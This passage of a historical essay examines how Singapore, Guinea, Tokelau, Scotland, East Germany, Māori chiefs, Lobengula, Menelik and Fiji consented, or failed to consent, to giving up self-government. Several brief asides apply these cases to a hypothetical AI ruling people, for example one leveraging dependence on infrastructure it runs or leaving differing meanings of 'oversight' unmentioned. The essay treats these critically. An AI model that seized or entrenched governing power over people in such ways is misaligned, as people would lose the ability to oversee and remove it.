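Singapore was a self-governing British colony in 1962, and its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, wanted it to join neighbouring Malaya in a new federation, Malaysia. On 1 September voters chose among three forms of merger, with no option to reject merger itself. Option A was the government's plan, which kept local control of education and labour. Option B was complete merger on the same footing as Malaya's existing states. Option C offered terms no less favourable than those for the British territories in Borneo.

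The main opposition party, the Barisan Sosialis, asked its supporters to hand in blank papers. Voting was compulsory, and the law let the government treat a blank paper as acceptance of the Legislative Assembly's decision, which was Option A. Even so, about 144,000 people, a quarter of those who voted, left their papers blank. Option A received 397,626 votes, or 71 percent of all papers.

Lee defended the ballot by arguing that every party in the Assembly accepted merger in principle, so only the terms were in question. Option B took up the opposition's demand for complete merger, although the government warned that many foreign-born residents would lose their citizenship under it. The defence has some merit, because leaving out an option that nobody supports does no harm. But the parties' agreement did not show that their voters agreed, and a government confident that they did had little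 to lose by offering a No. The Borneo territories, Sabah and Sarawak, had no referendum. Two commissions, one appointed by Britain and one by the UN, heard opinions there and reported that most people were in favour.

Option A would have beaten all the other ballot papers combined by more than two to one, so Singapore would probably have voted for merger on a fair ballot. We can't be certain, because some people who chose A may only have thought it the least bad of the three options. Whoever writes the ballot can also correct this kind of fault, as Britain did in Newfoundland in 1948 when it added union with Canada after an elected convention had left it out.

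Lee also thought that a small island without natural resources could not survive on its own, and many sensible people agreed. Singapore left Malaysia in 1965 and became one of the richest countries in the world. Nobody could have known in 1962 that this would happen, but it shows how badly experts can misjudge what a small state can do, and so how risky it is to let them decide what voters may consider.

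### The price of Guinea's No

In September 1958 Charles de Gaulle asked the whole French Republic, including its African territories, to approve a new constitution. In France, a No would only have rejected the text. In an African territory, a Yes meant joining a French Community, with self-government at home but French control of defence, foreign policy and currency, and a No meant immediate independence. De Gaulle was more generous than Britain in the Cameroons, because he put independence on the ballot, but he also warned territories against choosing it. In Conakry, Guinea's capital, on 25 August, the territory's leader, Sékou Touré, said in front of him that Guineans preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery. De Gaulle replied that France would not obstruct a No but would draw the consequences.

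On 28 September Guineans voted No by 1,136,324 to 56,981. Guinea became independent four days later, and France withdrew its aid and most of its officials, teachers and doctors. Departing officials took or destroyed files and equipment. After Guinea created its own currency in 1960, the French secret service flooded the country with forged banknotes.

Every other territory voted Yes. In Niger, where the head of government campaigned for a No, the French governor used the administration and the chiefs against him, and the official result was 78 percent Yes on a turnout below 40 percent. Elsewhere most leading politicians supported the Community, so fear does not explain the whole Yes vote.

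De Gaulle's defenders can fairly say that France had no duty to subsidize a state that had chosen to leave, and that it was honest to tell voters so in advance. Voters need to know the consequences of each answer, and Resolution 1541 later required full knowledge for this reason. A consequence becomes a penalty when the stronger party deliberately leaves people worse off than its departure alone would. By that standard, ending subsidies was permissible, but wrecking equipment and forging money were not. The sabotage came too late to sway the other territories, which had voted on the same day, but de Gaulle's warning had come early enough to do so.

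France soon showed that it had not needed to tie aid to a Yes vote. In 1960 it amended the constitution so that members of the Community could become independent without leaving it, and twelve African territories that had voted Yes were independent by the end of the year. Most kept French aid and advisers. If de Gaulle had offered those terms in 1958, many more territories might have accepted them. An AI that already ran hospitals, power grids and food distribution would be in a similar position to France's in 1958. It could allow people a free vote on its rule and truthfully say that it would stop work if they refused, but the vote would then measure how much they depended on it.

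### Tokelau's two refusals

Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of three Pacific atolls that then had about 1,500 inhabitants, voted in February 2006 and again in October 2007 on self-government in free association with New Zealand. Its own assembly had set a two-thirds majority as the threshold for the change. UN observers attended both votes.

| Vote | Yes | No | Yes share | Short of two thirds by |
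|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 349 | 232 | 60.1% | 39 votes |
| October 2007 | 446 | 246 | 64.5% | 16 votes |

New Zealand and the UN's decolonisation committee both wanted a Yes, and most voters voted Yes, but Tokelau's status did not change. New Zealand did not cut off aid or take away the islanders' citizenship. The ballot left out independence, but hardly anyone in Tokelau was asking for it, and voters could keep the status they had. Much of this was easy for New Zealand because it had no rival claimant to fear and no mines or bases to lose.

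The drawback of the two-thirds rule is that it protects whatever arrangement already exists. In 2007 just over a third of voters blocked free association, which the majority wanted, even though Tokelau would have remained free to change its status again. A two-thirds rule would make it harder to install an AI by a narrow vote, but if removing the AI also took two thirds, just over a third of voters could keep it in power.

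## Parliaments that gave up a state without asking the people

Tokelau's voters decided for themselves whether to change their status, but when one state joins another, a parliament has often decided for everyone. This raises the test of mandate, which is whether people who elected representatives to govern a state also authorized them to end it. Neither Scotland nor East Germany held a referendum before its parliament voted itself out of existence. The Scottish Parliament did so in 1707 despite loud public opposition, and East Germany's People's Chamber did so in 1990 with the support of most of the public.

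### How Scotland came to negotiate

Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but had separate parliaments. In the late 1690s Scottish investors tried to found a trading colony at Darien, in Panama. The colony failed and, according to History Revealed's *What were the Acts of Union?*, left Scotland on the brink of financial ruin. In 1701 the English Parliament settled the English succession on the German house of Hanover without consulting the Scots. The Scottish Parliament replied with the Act of Security, under which Scotland would choose a different monarch unless it first got guarantees against English interference.

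England retaliated in February 1705 with the Alien Act. According to Scottish Archives for Schools, a teaching site of the National Records of Scotland, the act threatened to treat Scots in England as aliens unless Scotland accepted the Hanoverian succession. It also threatened to shut out Scottish cattle, sheep, coal and linen unless the Scottish Parliament opened talks on union by December. England's Whig party had argued for using economic pressure to bring about union, according to UK Parliament's *Westminster passes the Alien Act 1705*. Westminster repealed the threats late that year, once the Scots had agreed to talks, so the act is a better explanation for Scotland's decision to negotiate than for its parliament's decision to ratify the result.

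The Scottish Parliament also gave up control over who would negotiate. The Duke of Hamilton, who led the opposition to union, unexpectedly proposed that Queen Anne should choose Scotland's commissioners. Bowie (2012) writes in *1707 and a nation divided on union* that he seems to have hoped she would pick him, but she picked supporters of union. In London the two teams met separately and communicated only in writing. The Scots asked to keep their own government, and the English refused. One of the Scots, the Earl of Mar, complained that what they were to discuss was "not in our choice".

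The treaty they signed in July 1706 replaced both parliaments with one at Westminster. Scotland got 16 seats in the Lords and 45 in the Commons, where England and Wales had 513. Scotland kept its own legal system, and a separate act protected its Presbyterian church. Scottish merchants gained free trade with England and its colonies. Scotland would receive £398,085 10s, known as the Equivalent, for taking on a share of England's national debt. Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Union Achieved* notes that this money was to compensate Darien's shareholders and pay overdue salaries to officials and the army.

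### The votes and the petitions

The Scottish Parliament debated the 25 articles one by one from October 1706 to January 1707. In *Treaty of Union*, Macinnes (1989) built a database of 30 recorded votes from the session. The table gives four of them, with the final result taken from the National Records.

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: uniting the two kingdoms | 116 | 83 |
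| Article 2: Hanoverian succession | 116 | 57 |
| Article 3: a single parliament | 113 | 83 |
| Article 4: free trade | 154 | 19 |
| Ratification of the whole treaty | 110 | 67 |

Many members who opposed union evidently still wanted access to English markets. The opposition carried only one amendment, on the salt tax, by a single vote. In the final vote, 46 members were absent or abstained.

Crowds rioted in Edinburgh and Glasgow, and people in several towns burned the articles. Parliament received about 80 local petitions against the treaty, with more than 20,000 signatures, and none in favour. Macinnes found no member who noticeably changed how he voted after his constituents petitioned. Mar did not think the petitioners were fit to judge the question.

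The number of Scots who opposed the Union is less certain. Sir John Clerk, one of the commissioners who negotiated it, wrote that "not even one per cent" approved of what Parliament was doing. Elsewhere he put the opposition at three quarters or more, so these were probably not careful counts. Fewer than one in ten adult men signed the petitions against the Union, although the organizers recruited anyone they could reach, including people who could not write. *Regrets?*, a Times Higher Education review of Whatley and Patrick's *The Scots and the Union*, infers "a mass of resigned acceptance" among the rest. The petitions still show that organized opinion was overwhelmingly hostile.

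The Scottish Parliament's leaders seem to have expected to lose an election. Opponents of the treaty asked for an election to choose Scotland's first 45 members of the new House of Commons. According to History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026), the Scottish Parliament instead chose them from among its own members, to avoid the risk that voters would return an anti-Union majority. Scottish voters first elected members to Westminster in 1708, a year after the Union took effect.

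### Whether members had authority to end their parliament

Contemporaries argued about the mandate in terms very close to Locke's. Two Scottish law officers had raised the problem when Charles II proposed a union in 1670. Bowie (2022), in *Popular or parliamentary sovereignty?*, explains that Sir John Nisbet thought members of Parliament could decide ordinary business freely but needed "special Authority" to change the fundamentals of the constitution. Sir George Mackenzie wanted members to consult their constituents and then agree unanimously. In 1706 the minister Robert Wylie reprinted both opinions, and a pamphlet attributed to Andrew Fletcher, a leading opponent of union, called members "but Administrators".

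The queen's managers replied that the proclamation summoning the Parliament had mentioned union, so members had full authority to decide on it. This was a fair answer to anyone who claimed the subject had come as a surprise. But Scott (2005), in *Why Did the Scottish Parliament Accept the Treaty of Union?*, points out that "union" was then a very general word that could mean an alliance or a trade agreement between independent countries. Electors who knew their representatives might discuss union had not necessarily authorized them to abolish the Parliament.

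The Earl of Cromarty went further, arguing that the Scottish people had given their power to the king and his great council in ancient times, so members of parliament could enact the Union whatever their constituents thought. If that were right, no parliament could ever lack a mandate. Locke's point about posterity also counts against the argument, since the ancient Scots could not bind the Scots of 1706.

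It would be unfair to blame the Parliament for not holding a modern referendum, because the electorate was tiny and town councils usually chose the members for the burghs. Wylie wanted only the consent of freeholders, the property owners whose rights were at stake. But Scots had more practical ways to consult people. Opponents proposed a new election, a special convention, and a recess so that members could return to their constituencies. The pamphleteer James Hodges wanted an assembly of all freeborn subjects, including "All the Boanie Lasses". There was a precedent for involving everyone, because in 1643 the government had required every adult to swear to uphold an alliance with England.

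Bowie notes that many of the people who made these arguments cared more about stopping the Union than about popular consent. Fletcher had spent years defending the Parliament's powers against the crown before he argued that those powers had limits. That makes him inconsistent, but the government could still have met his objection by calling an election.

### Bribery or conviction

Robert Burns wrote that the Scots had been "bought and sold for English gold", and many historians have agreed. Before the session the English treasury secretly advanced £20,000, officially to pay overdue salaries. Supporters also received titles, posts and pensions. Many members of the Squadrone Volante, a small party whose roughly 25 votes were crucial, had lost money at Darien, and the government promised the party control over the compensation.

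Scott thinks the treaty passed because of bribery and the fear of invasion. He notes that the same members had passed the defiant Act of Security a few years earlier. He thinks trade cannot explain the change, because the Convention of Royal Burghs, which represented the trading towns, petitioned against the treaty. England moved troops to the border during the debates, and Clerk later wrote that the alternative to union was conquest.

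Whatley (2014), in *An expert guide to the Union of 1707*, accepts that inducements and veiled threats were used but thinks they only partly explain the union. Many of the Scots who led the campaign for union were moderate Presbyterians who had suffered under the Stuart kings. They feared that the Stuarts would return with help from Catholic France, and wanted union to prevent it. *Persistence, Principle and Patriotism in the Making of the Union of 1707* (2007) reports that almost half the members of 1706 had also sat in the Parliament that followed the revolution of 1688. Most of that group supported union, and they had held their beliefs long before anyone offered them money in 1706.

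Macinnes's figures support part of each account. He identified 39 members who voted consistently for union in more than twenty divisions without tangible reward. The Duke of Queensberry, the queen's commissioner, received £12,325 of the secret money, although he had no vote. Macinnes thinks he used it to pay spies and agents provocateurs, and probably to make unrecorded payments to waverers. The rest seems to have kept existing supporters loyal more than it converted opponents. But the treaty would have failed if 22 of its 110 supporters had switched sides, so rewards could have decided the outcome without swaying many people.

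The dispute matters less than one might expect to whether members had a mandate. Bribery would show that they betrayed their constituents' trust, but even a member who sincerely believed in union needed authority to abolish the body to which he had been elected. Sincere belief helps explain the result, but it didn't give members that authority.

### East Germany's two routes to unity

In 1949 West Germany adopted the Basic Law, which its founders described as provisional because eastern Germany could not take part. It allowed two routes to unification. Article 23 listed the states where the Basic Law applied and provided for it to take effect in "other parts of Germany" when they joined, as translated in Rehberg (2019). The Saar, which France had separated from Germany again after the Second World War, joined by this route in 1957. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution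 that the German people had freely chosen came into force.

East Germany opened its borders in November 1989 and held its first free parliamentary election on 18 March 1990. Turnout was 93 percent. The Alliance for Germany, a group of conservative parties backed by the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised rapid accession under Article 23 and won 48 percent of the vote. The Social Democrats, who also wanted unity but preferred a slower route with a new constitution, won 22 percent. The former communists won 16 percent, and Alliance 90, formed by civil rights groups that had led the 1989 protests, won 3 percent.

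This election came close to a referendum on unity. Voters knew that the new parliament might be East Germany's last, and they could vote for parties that wanted to unify more slowly. The result showed less clear support for quick accession, because the party group that campaigned for it fell just short of a majority. But polls in February 1990 found that about 84 percent of East Germans and nearly 90 percent of West Germans supported accession under the Basic Law, according to *Constitutional Issues*, a text from an online exhibition on the East German revolution.

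The Social Democrats then joined the governing coalition and accepted Article 23. On 23 August the People's Chamber voted for accession by 294 to 62, with 7 abstentions. Negotiators were still finishing the Unification Treaty, which the two governments signed on 31 August. The treaty had 45 articles and long appendices. *German Unity*, from the same exhibition, explains that it extended the whole West German legal system to the East. Both parliaments approved it on 20 September, and East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October. Voters in March could not have known these terms, though the deputies who approved them had a recent mandate for unity.

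East Germans also voted in a national election sooner after union than the Scots had. The People's Chamber sent 144 of its members to the West German parliament, the Bundestag, and all of Germany then voted on 2 December.

### The case for and against a new constitution

In April 1990, Alliance 90 and the Greens submitted a draft constitution to the People's Chamber. They wanted citizens to take part directly in founding the new state. The other parties rejected the draft because they feared it would delay unification.

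They had good reasons to hurry. Thousands of people were leaving East Germany every week early in 1990, and its economy was collapsing. Unification also needed the Soviet Union's agreement, and nobody could be sure how long Mikhail Gorbachev would remain in power to give it. The Basic Law had protected rights and kept governments stable for forty years. A new constitution would have opened all of that to negotiation, since some lawyers argued that the reunited people would not be bound by the Basic Law at all, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *German Reunification*.

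The argument against uniting Germany without a new constitution is that Article 146 of the Basic Law had promised the German people a free decision, which they never made. West Germans had not voted on the Basic Law itself either, since state parliaments ratified it in 1949. Accession also made unity look like an enlargement of West Germany, because the united country kept West Germany's name and West German laws changed far less than East German ones.

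East Germans did influence the terms. The legal scholar Jaggi argues that they wanted the Basic Law, but only on certain conditions, and that they brought important parts of their own constitutional agenda into united Germany. For example, the treaty let East Germany's more liberal abortion law remain in force in the east for a time.

The need for speed justified accession in 1990, but it did not justify never voting on a constitution, since Germany could have united first and voted later. The Unification Treaty recommended that the Bundestag and the states' chamber consider a referendum under Article 146 within two years. They made modest amendments to the constitution but held no referendum.

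Later surveys suggest that East Germans approve of unity but are less happy with how it turned out. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that about nine in ten people in both parts of the country considered unification a good thing for Germany. According to the federal government's report on unity that year, only 38 percent of East Germans thought unification had been a success, and 57 percent felt like second-class citizens. Neither finding is about Article 23. Job losses after 1990 explain much of the resentment, and a referendum on a constitution would not have prevented them. People can regret the results of something they freely chose. But East Germans could not reverse the choice, so accession fails the test of revocability, though it does well on most of the other tests.

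### Whether popular support can supply a missing mandate

A defender of parliamentary transfers can argue that a mandate exists to protect the people's wishes, so if the people support a decision, it hardly matters who made it. Under the law of agency, if an agent sells a house without permission, the owner can approve the sale afterwards and make it binding. A people could likewise approve what its parliament did without authority.

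An owner can adopt a sale made without her permission only if she knows what happened and is free to reject it. The Scots of 1707 were not free to reject the Union. The British Parliament nearly voted to end it in 1713, but the Scottish members were too few to end it by themselves. In 2014 Scottish voters chose by 55 to 45 percent to stay in the United Kingdom. That is good evidence that they consented to the Union as it stood in 2014, but not that the Scottish Parliament had authority to create it three centuries earlier.

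Locke held that only the people can transfer the power to make laws. A legislature therefore cannot give that power away even when the public supports the transfer, because public support does not enlarge the power the legislature was given. He adds that if the legislature is altered, the government dissolves and the people have to decide who will make laws next. On this view, the Scottish transfer was illegitimate. The East German transfer is easier to defend, because voters had just elected a new parliament in a campaign about ending the state. Their support counted because they had expressed it by voting before the transfer, with other parties to choose from.

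A strict reading of Locke's rule would forbid much of what modern parliaments do. They let ministries and central banks make binding rules, and most members of the European Union ratified the Lisbon Treaty, which extended the Union's powers, by parliamentary vote alone. Such arrangements are easier to defend when a later parliament can take the power back. Newfoundland's legislature went further in 1933, when it asked Britain to suspend self-government. Locke's objection is strongest when a legislature abolishes itself or gives its power to someone who need not return it.

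A parliament that let an AI write regulations, while keeping the power to repeal them, would therefore be delegating as parliaments already do, but it would need voters' specific authority to give an AI the final say over laws. A vague manifesto promise to "use AI in government" would be no better than the mention of union in Queen Anne's proclamation. Voters would also be giving up more than Scottish electors or East German citizens did, because those groups could still help choose the legislature that replaced their own, while people under AI rule might have no lawmakers left to elect.

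## Colonial treaties that the two sides understood differently

Many African and Pacific rulers who signed treaties with European empires did not know what they were agreeing to, unlike the members of the Scottish Parliament, who understood the Union because they argued over every article of it in 1707. Some rulers signed a text in their own language while the empire relied on a different text, and some signed because of spoken promises that nobody wrote down. These treaties are the most relevant cases for the test of shared terms.

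### Cession, protection and the value of a signature

A treaty of cession, such as the Deed of Cession that Fiji's chiefs signed in 1874, let the new sovereign make law in the territory and even transfer the territory to a third power. Under a treaty of protection, the ruler was supposed to remain sovereign at home but gave up control of foreign relations in return for the protector's promise to keep other powers out. In practice, colonial officials often governed protectorates much like colonies, so a ruler who had given up only foreign relations could also lose control of domestic affairs without signing anything more.

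European governments wanted chiefs' signatures on treaties partly to show each other. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, they agreed to notify one another of new possessions and protectorates on the African coast, and a treaty with a chief's mark on it was evidence for a claim that was easy to get.

Britain had another reason to seek consent in New Zealand, because it had already treated the Māori as independent. In 1834 the crew of a British warship fired a 21-gun salute to a flag that northern chiefs had chosen, and in 1835 chiefs declared that only they could make law in their territories. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014) recounts that the New Zealand Association, a London group planning a settler colony, accepted in 1837 that it would first need Māori consent by treaty. Francis Baring, a member of parliament who supported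 the group, also claimed that Captain Cook's discovery gave Britain rights "as against other European nations". In 1839 the government told Captain William Hobson to obtain a cession from the chiefs.

### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Hobson and his aides wrote the treaty in English. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight, and on 5 February 1840 Henry read the translation to chiefs gathered at Waitangi, in the far north.

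| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, over their land |
| 2 | They keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property, and the Crown has the first right to buy land | They keep *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures, and sell land through the Queen's agent |
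| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

Missionaries had formed the word *kāwanatanga* from *kāwana*, their version of "governor". According to Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty*, "sovereignty" in the British sense had no direct translation in Māori society. But Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* reports that some historians think *mana* or *tino rangatiratanga* would have conveyed sovereignty better. Williams knew both terms and had used *mana* for sovereign authority when he translated the 1835 declaration. He also wanted the treaty to succeed, and chiefs would probably have balked at giving up their *mana*. Nobody has shown whether he softened the wording on purpose.

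Article 2 makes the problem worse. The English text let the chiefs keep their property under a new sovereign, while the Māori text let them keep the authority that a cession would have taken away.

### Who signed and who refused

The chiefs debated for most of 5 February. Te Kemara, one of the main opponents, said he might agree if he and the governor were to be equals, but not if the governor was to be high and he low. He signed the next day. As the signing began, the missionary printer William Colenso asked Hobson whether the chiefs understood what they were signing. By Colenso's account, Hobson answered that he had done all he could, and that it was not his fault if they did not understand.

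Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed at Waitangi that day, and another 70 signed at two places nearby within a week. Officials and missionaries then carried copies around the country. By September more than 500 chiefs had signed, all but about 39 of them on a Māori text. At Kaitaia in April, Nōpera Panakareao recommended the treaty, saying that only the shadow of the land would go to the Queen and the substance would stay with Māori. Within a year he had concluded the opposite.

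Several powerful leaders refused to sign, including Te Wherowhero of Waikato and Mananui Te Heuheu of Ngāti Tūwharetoa, in the centre of the North Island. Their refusal made no difference, so Waitangi does as badly as any of the rigged plebiscites on the test of effective refusal. On 21 May, with signatures still coming in, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole North Island by cession and over the South Island by discovery. In 1858 several tribes made Te Wherowhero their king. Three years after his death, British troops invaded the Waikato, and the colonial government then confiscated much of its land.

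### What the northern chiefs agreed to

In 1975 New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty. The Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises its findings on the first three signings. Britain meant to acquire sovereignty, but Hobson and his agents did not explain this. They told the chiefs that a governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori, and that the chiefs would keep their independence and full authority. The chiefs consented to that, expecting to be the governor's equals, with a different sphere of influence, and to settle case by case what would happen where the two populations mixed.

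Despite the misunderstanding, the Tribunal looked for an agreement in what the chiefs were prepared to accept, given the explanations and assurances they had heard. It did so because Britain had drafted and presented the treaty and so had to make its intentions clear. Under this approach, a misunderstanding binds the weaker party only to the narrower bargain. The same approach would suit a charter for AI rule. People and the AI might attach different meanings to words such as "wellbeing" or "oversight", and the AI would be more likely to notice the difference. If it kept quiet, it could not later hold people to its own reading.

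The finding reversed earlier Tribunal reports on sovereignty, as the NZ Herald notes, and it has serious critics. The Māori text gave the Queen governorship "for ever", and some northern chiefs had been to Sydney and seen a governor at work. Te Kemara's speech suggests he knew the governor might rank above him. In 1860 more than a hundred chiefs met at Kohimarama, near Auckland, and passed a resolution that referred to their recognition of the Queen's sovereignty. Āpirana Ngata, a leading Māori politician, explained the Treaty in 1922 as a transfer of authority to the Crown.

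But the 1860 conference came twenty years later, and the governor had chosen whom to invite. The speeches at Waitangi are better evidence, and they fit the Tribunal's account more easily. The chiefs saw that a governor might become their superior, objected, and signed after being given assurances. So the northern chiefs probably did not cede sovereignty. The Tribunal's finding covers only the signings of February 1840, however, and chiefs elsewhere heard other explanations.

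Leaving relations to be negotiated later seemed safe in 1840, when New Zealand had only about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori. By the end of the 1850s settlers outnumbered Māori and decided most of the open questions in their own favour. The Waitangi Tribunal (2022) found that the Crown's dealings with northern Māori between 1840 and 1900 had breached the Treaty and caused "severe and lasting prejudice".

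The Tribunal found that the Crown did not acquire sovereignty through an informed cession by those chiefs, but left open how it did acquire the sovereignty it now exercises. The most natural answer is Hume's, that the Crown's authority rests on long possession and the usefulness of settled government. Those grounds may be enough to justify obeying New Zealand's laws today, but they do not amount to consent.

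### The dispute in New Zealand politics

Politicians still argue about the cession because many New Zealand laws refer to the "principles" of the Treaty. The ACT party holds that the chiefs ceded sovereignty completely (Rātana, 2026, *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi*). Its Treaty Principles Bill would have defined the principles as parliamentary sovereignty, equal rights for everyone, and protection for tribal rights recognised in settlements. The National Party, ACT's larger coalition partner, agreed to support the bill only through its early stages. The bill set off the biggest race relations protest in the country's history, according to iNFOnews' *New Zealand lawmakers reject proposed law to redefine the country’s founding Treaty* (2025). Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025.

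The government continued with a separate review. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* reports that in February 2026 ministers decided to change 19 acts so that none would require officials to do more than "take into account" the Treaty or its principles. Some had required them to "give effect" to the principles. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, said the aim was consistency and certainty. In July the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) found that the decision breached the Treaty because ministers had acted on a flawed rationale, without supporting evidence or meaningful engagement with Māori. The Tribunal's recommendations do not bind the government.

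ACT then campaigned on winding up the Tribunal once it has dealt with the remaining historical claims. The coalition lost its majority in the November election and now needs the small Opportunity party, which insists on leaving the Tribunal alone. Chapman (2026) reports in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* that talks were still under way on 1 December.

### Lobengula and Menelik

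On 30 October 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, gave Charles Rudd, an agent of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, exclusive rights to the minerals in his kingdom. He never signed a cession of the kingdom itself. In return for the mineral rights he was to receive £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and either a gunboat on the Zambezi or £500. The document omitted two promises that Rudd's party had also made, according to a later account by Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted: to bring in no more than ten white men and to obey the king's laws.

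Within months Lobengula learned that newspapers were reporting he had granted away all his country's minerals. He publicly suspended the concession, sent envoys to London, and wrote to Queen Victoria that the men had told him the paper contained only his words and theirs. But in October 1889 she granted Rhodes's British South Africa Company a charter that let it govern as well as mine. The company used the concession to get the charter, although a right to dig for minerals includes no right to make laws. Its settlers arrived in 1890, and in 1893 it went to war with Lobengula and destroyed his kingdom.

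In 1918 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, Britain's highest court for colonial appeals, held that the unallocated land belonged to the Crown by conquest. The company, which had relied on King Lobengula's signature for thirty years, lost its claim. The court dismissed as worthless a separate land concession that Lobengula had granted in 1891 and the company had bought.

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had a similar complaint about the Treaty of Wuchale, which he signed with Italy in May 1889. The Amharic text of article 17 allowed him to use the Italian government for his dealings with other powers, but the Italian text required him to, and Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik renounced the treaty in 1893, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, and got a new treaty that cancelled the old one and recognised Ethiopia's independence. Both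 rulers protested as soon as they discovered the other side's reading, but Menelik's protest succeeded because he had an army that could win a war.

### How international courts have treated these agreements

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if fraud led it to sign, but the convention does not apply to earlier treaties. Judges assess colonial agreements under the law of the time, which Europeans made.

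In its 1975 advisory opinion on Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that the territory was not *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, when Spain began colonising it in 1884. Nomadic tribes lived there under chiefs who could represent them, and Spain itself had claimed to rule through agreements with those chiefs. The court said that states had generally acquired sovereignty over such peoples through agreements with local rulers, not by occupying empty land. The signatures on these agreements therefore matter, because the opinion implies that the colonial power needed somebody's agreement.

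In Cameroon v. Nigeria, decided in 2002, the court required little of an agreement. Both countries claimed the Bakassi peninsula. In 1884 the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar had accepted Britain's "protection" and promised to make no treaties with other powers without its approval. In 1913 Britain put Bakassi on the German side of a new border. Nigeria argued that a protector could not give away land it did not own.

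The court rejected this argument. Britain had made about 350 such treaties in the region, and the judges thought that the 1884 treaty had not created a true international protectorate. They cited a 1928 arbitration that described agreements of this kind as "not an agreement between equals". They also found no evidence that the chiefs had protested in 1913. The court held that the treaty kept the legal effect it had at the time, even if nobody could acquire territory this way today. The court awarded Bakassi to Cameroon by 13 votes to 3. Nobody consulted the inhabitants, most of whom considered themselves Nigerian.

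It is reasonable to judge old treaties by the law of their time, since otherwise many African borders would be open to challenge. But the chiefs of Old Calabar had good grounds for reading their treaty differently. In July 1884 the British consul, Edward Hewett, told another ruler on that coast, King Jaja of Opobo, that the Queen did not want his country and that it would stay under his government. Britain deported Jaja three years later. The 2002 judgment settled which of two modern states owned Bakassi, but it is not evidence that the chiefs consented to Britain handing it over.

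### Chiefs who understood the bargain

Some signatories had their own reasons for agreeing. At Waitangi, Tāmati Wāka Nene told the other chiefs that it was too late to turn Europeans away, and asked Hobson to stay as a judge and peacemaker. Even Lobengula, whose court was crowded with concession hunters, hoped that dealing with one strong company would get rid of the others.

The most successful were three Tswana chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, whose lands lay in the British protectorate of Bechuanaland. When Britain planned to hand the territory to Rhodes's company in 1895, they travelled to England. They had no vote there, but they reached voters by touring the country with the help of churches and temperance societies, and they persuaded the colonial secretary to leave most of their land under the Crown. Bechuanaland became independent as Botswana in 1966.

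These cases show that a weak people can knowingly accept a stronger power's protection and benefit from it, so the signatories of some treaties of protection probably did consent. But the cases are weak evidence that signatories ceded sovereignty. Nene asked for a peacemaker, and Khama wanted protection against a company that might take his land. The better these men understood their agreements, the less plausible it is that they gave away something that neither the text in their own language nor the spoken explanations had mentioned.

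A chief who understood and accepted a full cession still needed a mandate from the people he was binding. A Māori chief spoke for his own *hapū*, or kin group, and usually needed its support, so Nene could not consent for Waikato.

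## Giving up self-government in a crisis in Fiji and Newfoundland

Fiji's chiefs understood what they were giving up when they ceded their islands to Britain in 1874 better than the chiefs at Waitangi had. Newfoundland's legislature also understood what it was requesting when it asked Britain to suspend self-government in 1933. But both agreed to give up power because refusing looked ruinous, which is the problem that the test of a tolerable alternative addresses. Newfoundlanders voted to join Canada in 1948, when conditions were much better.

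### Fiji's debts and the offers Britain turned down

Seru Cakobau, chief of the small island of Bau, called himself king of Fiji but held power over less than a third of the islands. The United States nevertheless held him responsible for $45,000 of damage to its citizens' property. On 8 October 1858, he promised under pressure to pay within a year (Drus 1950, *The Colonial Office and the Annexation of Fiji*). Four days later he signed a deed, drawn up by the British consul, that ceded all of Fiji to Britain. Britain declined that offer in 1862 and another in 1871. William Gladstone, later prime minister, had thanked God in a private letter that the islands were not British.

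A Melbourne company eventually paid about £9,000 towards the American claim in return for land, most of which was not Cakobau's to give. The debts of 1874 came later, from the national government that white settlers set up in Cakobau's name in 1871. In two years, that government spent £124,000 and ran up debts of £87,000. London sent Commodore James Goodenough and Consul Edgar Layard to investigate. Their report, which the American minister in London forwarded to Washington in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*, found that nearly all the money had been spent for the settlers' purposes. The chiefs had taken responsibility for the debt without understanding what they owed.

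Civil war was also possible. Ma'afu, a Tongan prince who ruled the eastern islands, had ordered 200 rifles, and the commissioners thought only a British warship was holding the government together.

### From a refusal to an unconditional cession

The chiefs met at Bau in early March 1874. Goodenough told them that Britain would prefer an effective local government, but then pressed Cakobau to say when he would answer. Cakobau replied that he could name an hour for yams or a pig, but that a country given to England was "parted with … forever" (Spurway, 2015, *Ma`afu, prince of Tonga, chief of Fiji*). On 6 March he and the chiefs refused to cede the country because they feared for their land and authority.

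Cakobau withdrew the refusal on 19 March, after thirteen days. He had asked his chief secretary, John Thurston, to form a new government, but Goodenough would not accept Thurston and told Cakobau that the old arrangements could not continue. Spurway describes Goodenough's tone as bullying, but concludes that there was no feasible alternative to cession, because the chiefs could not govern the settlers.

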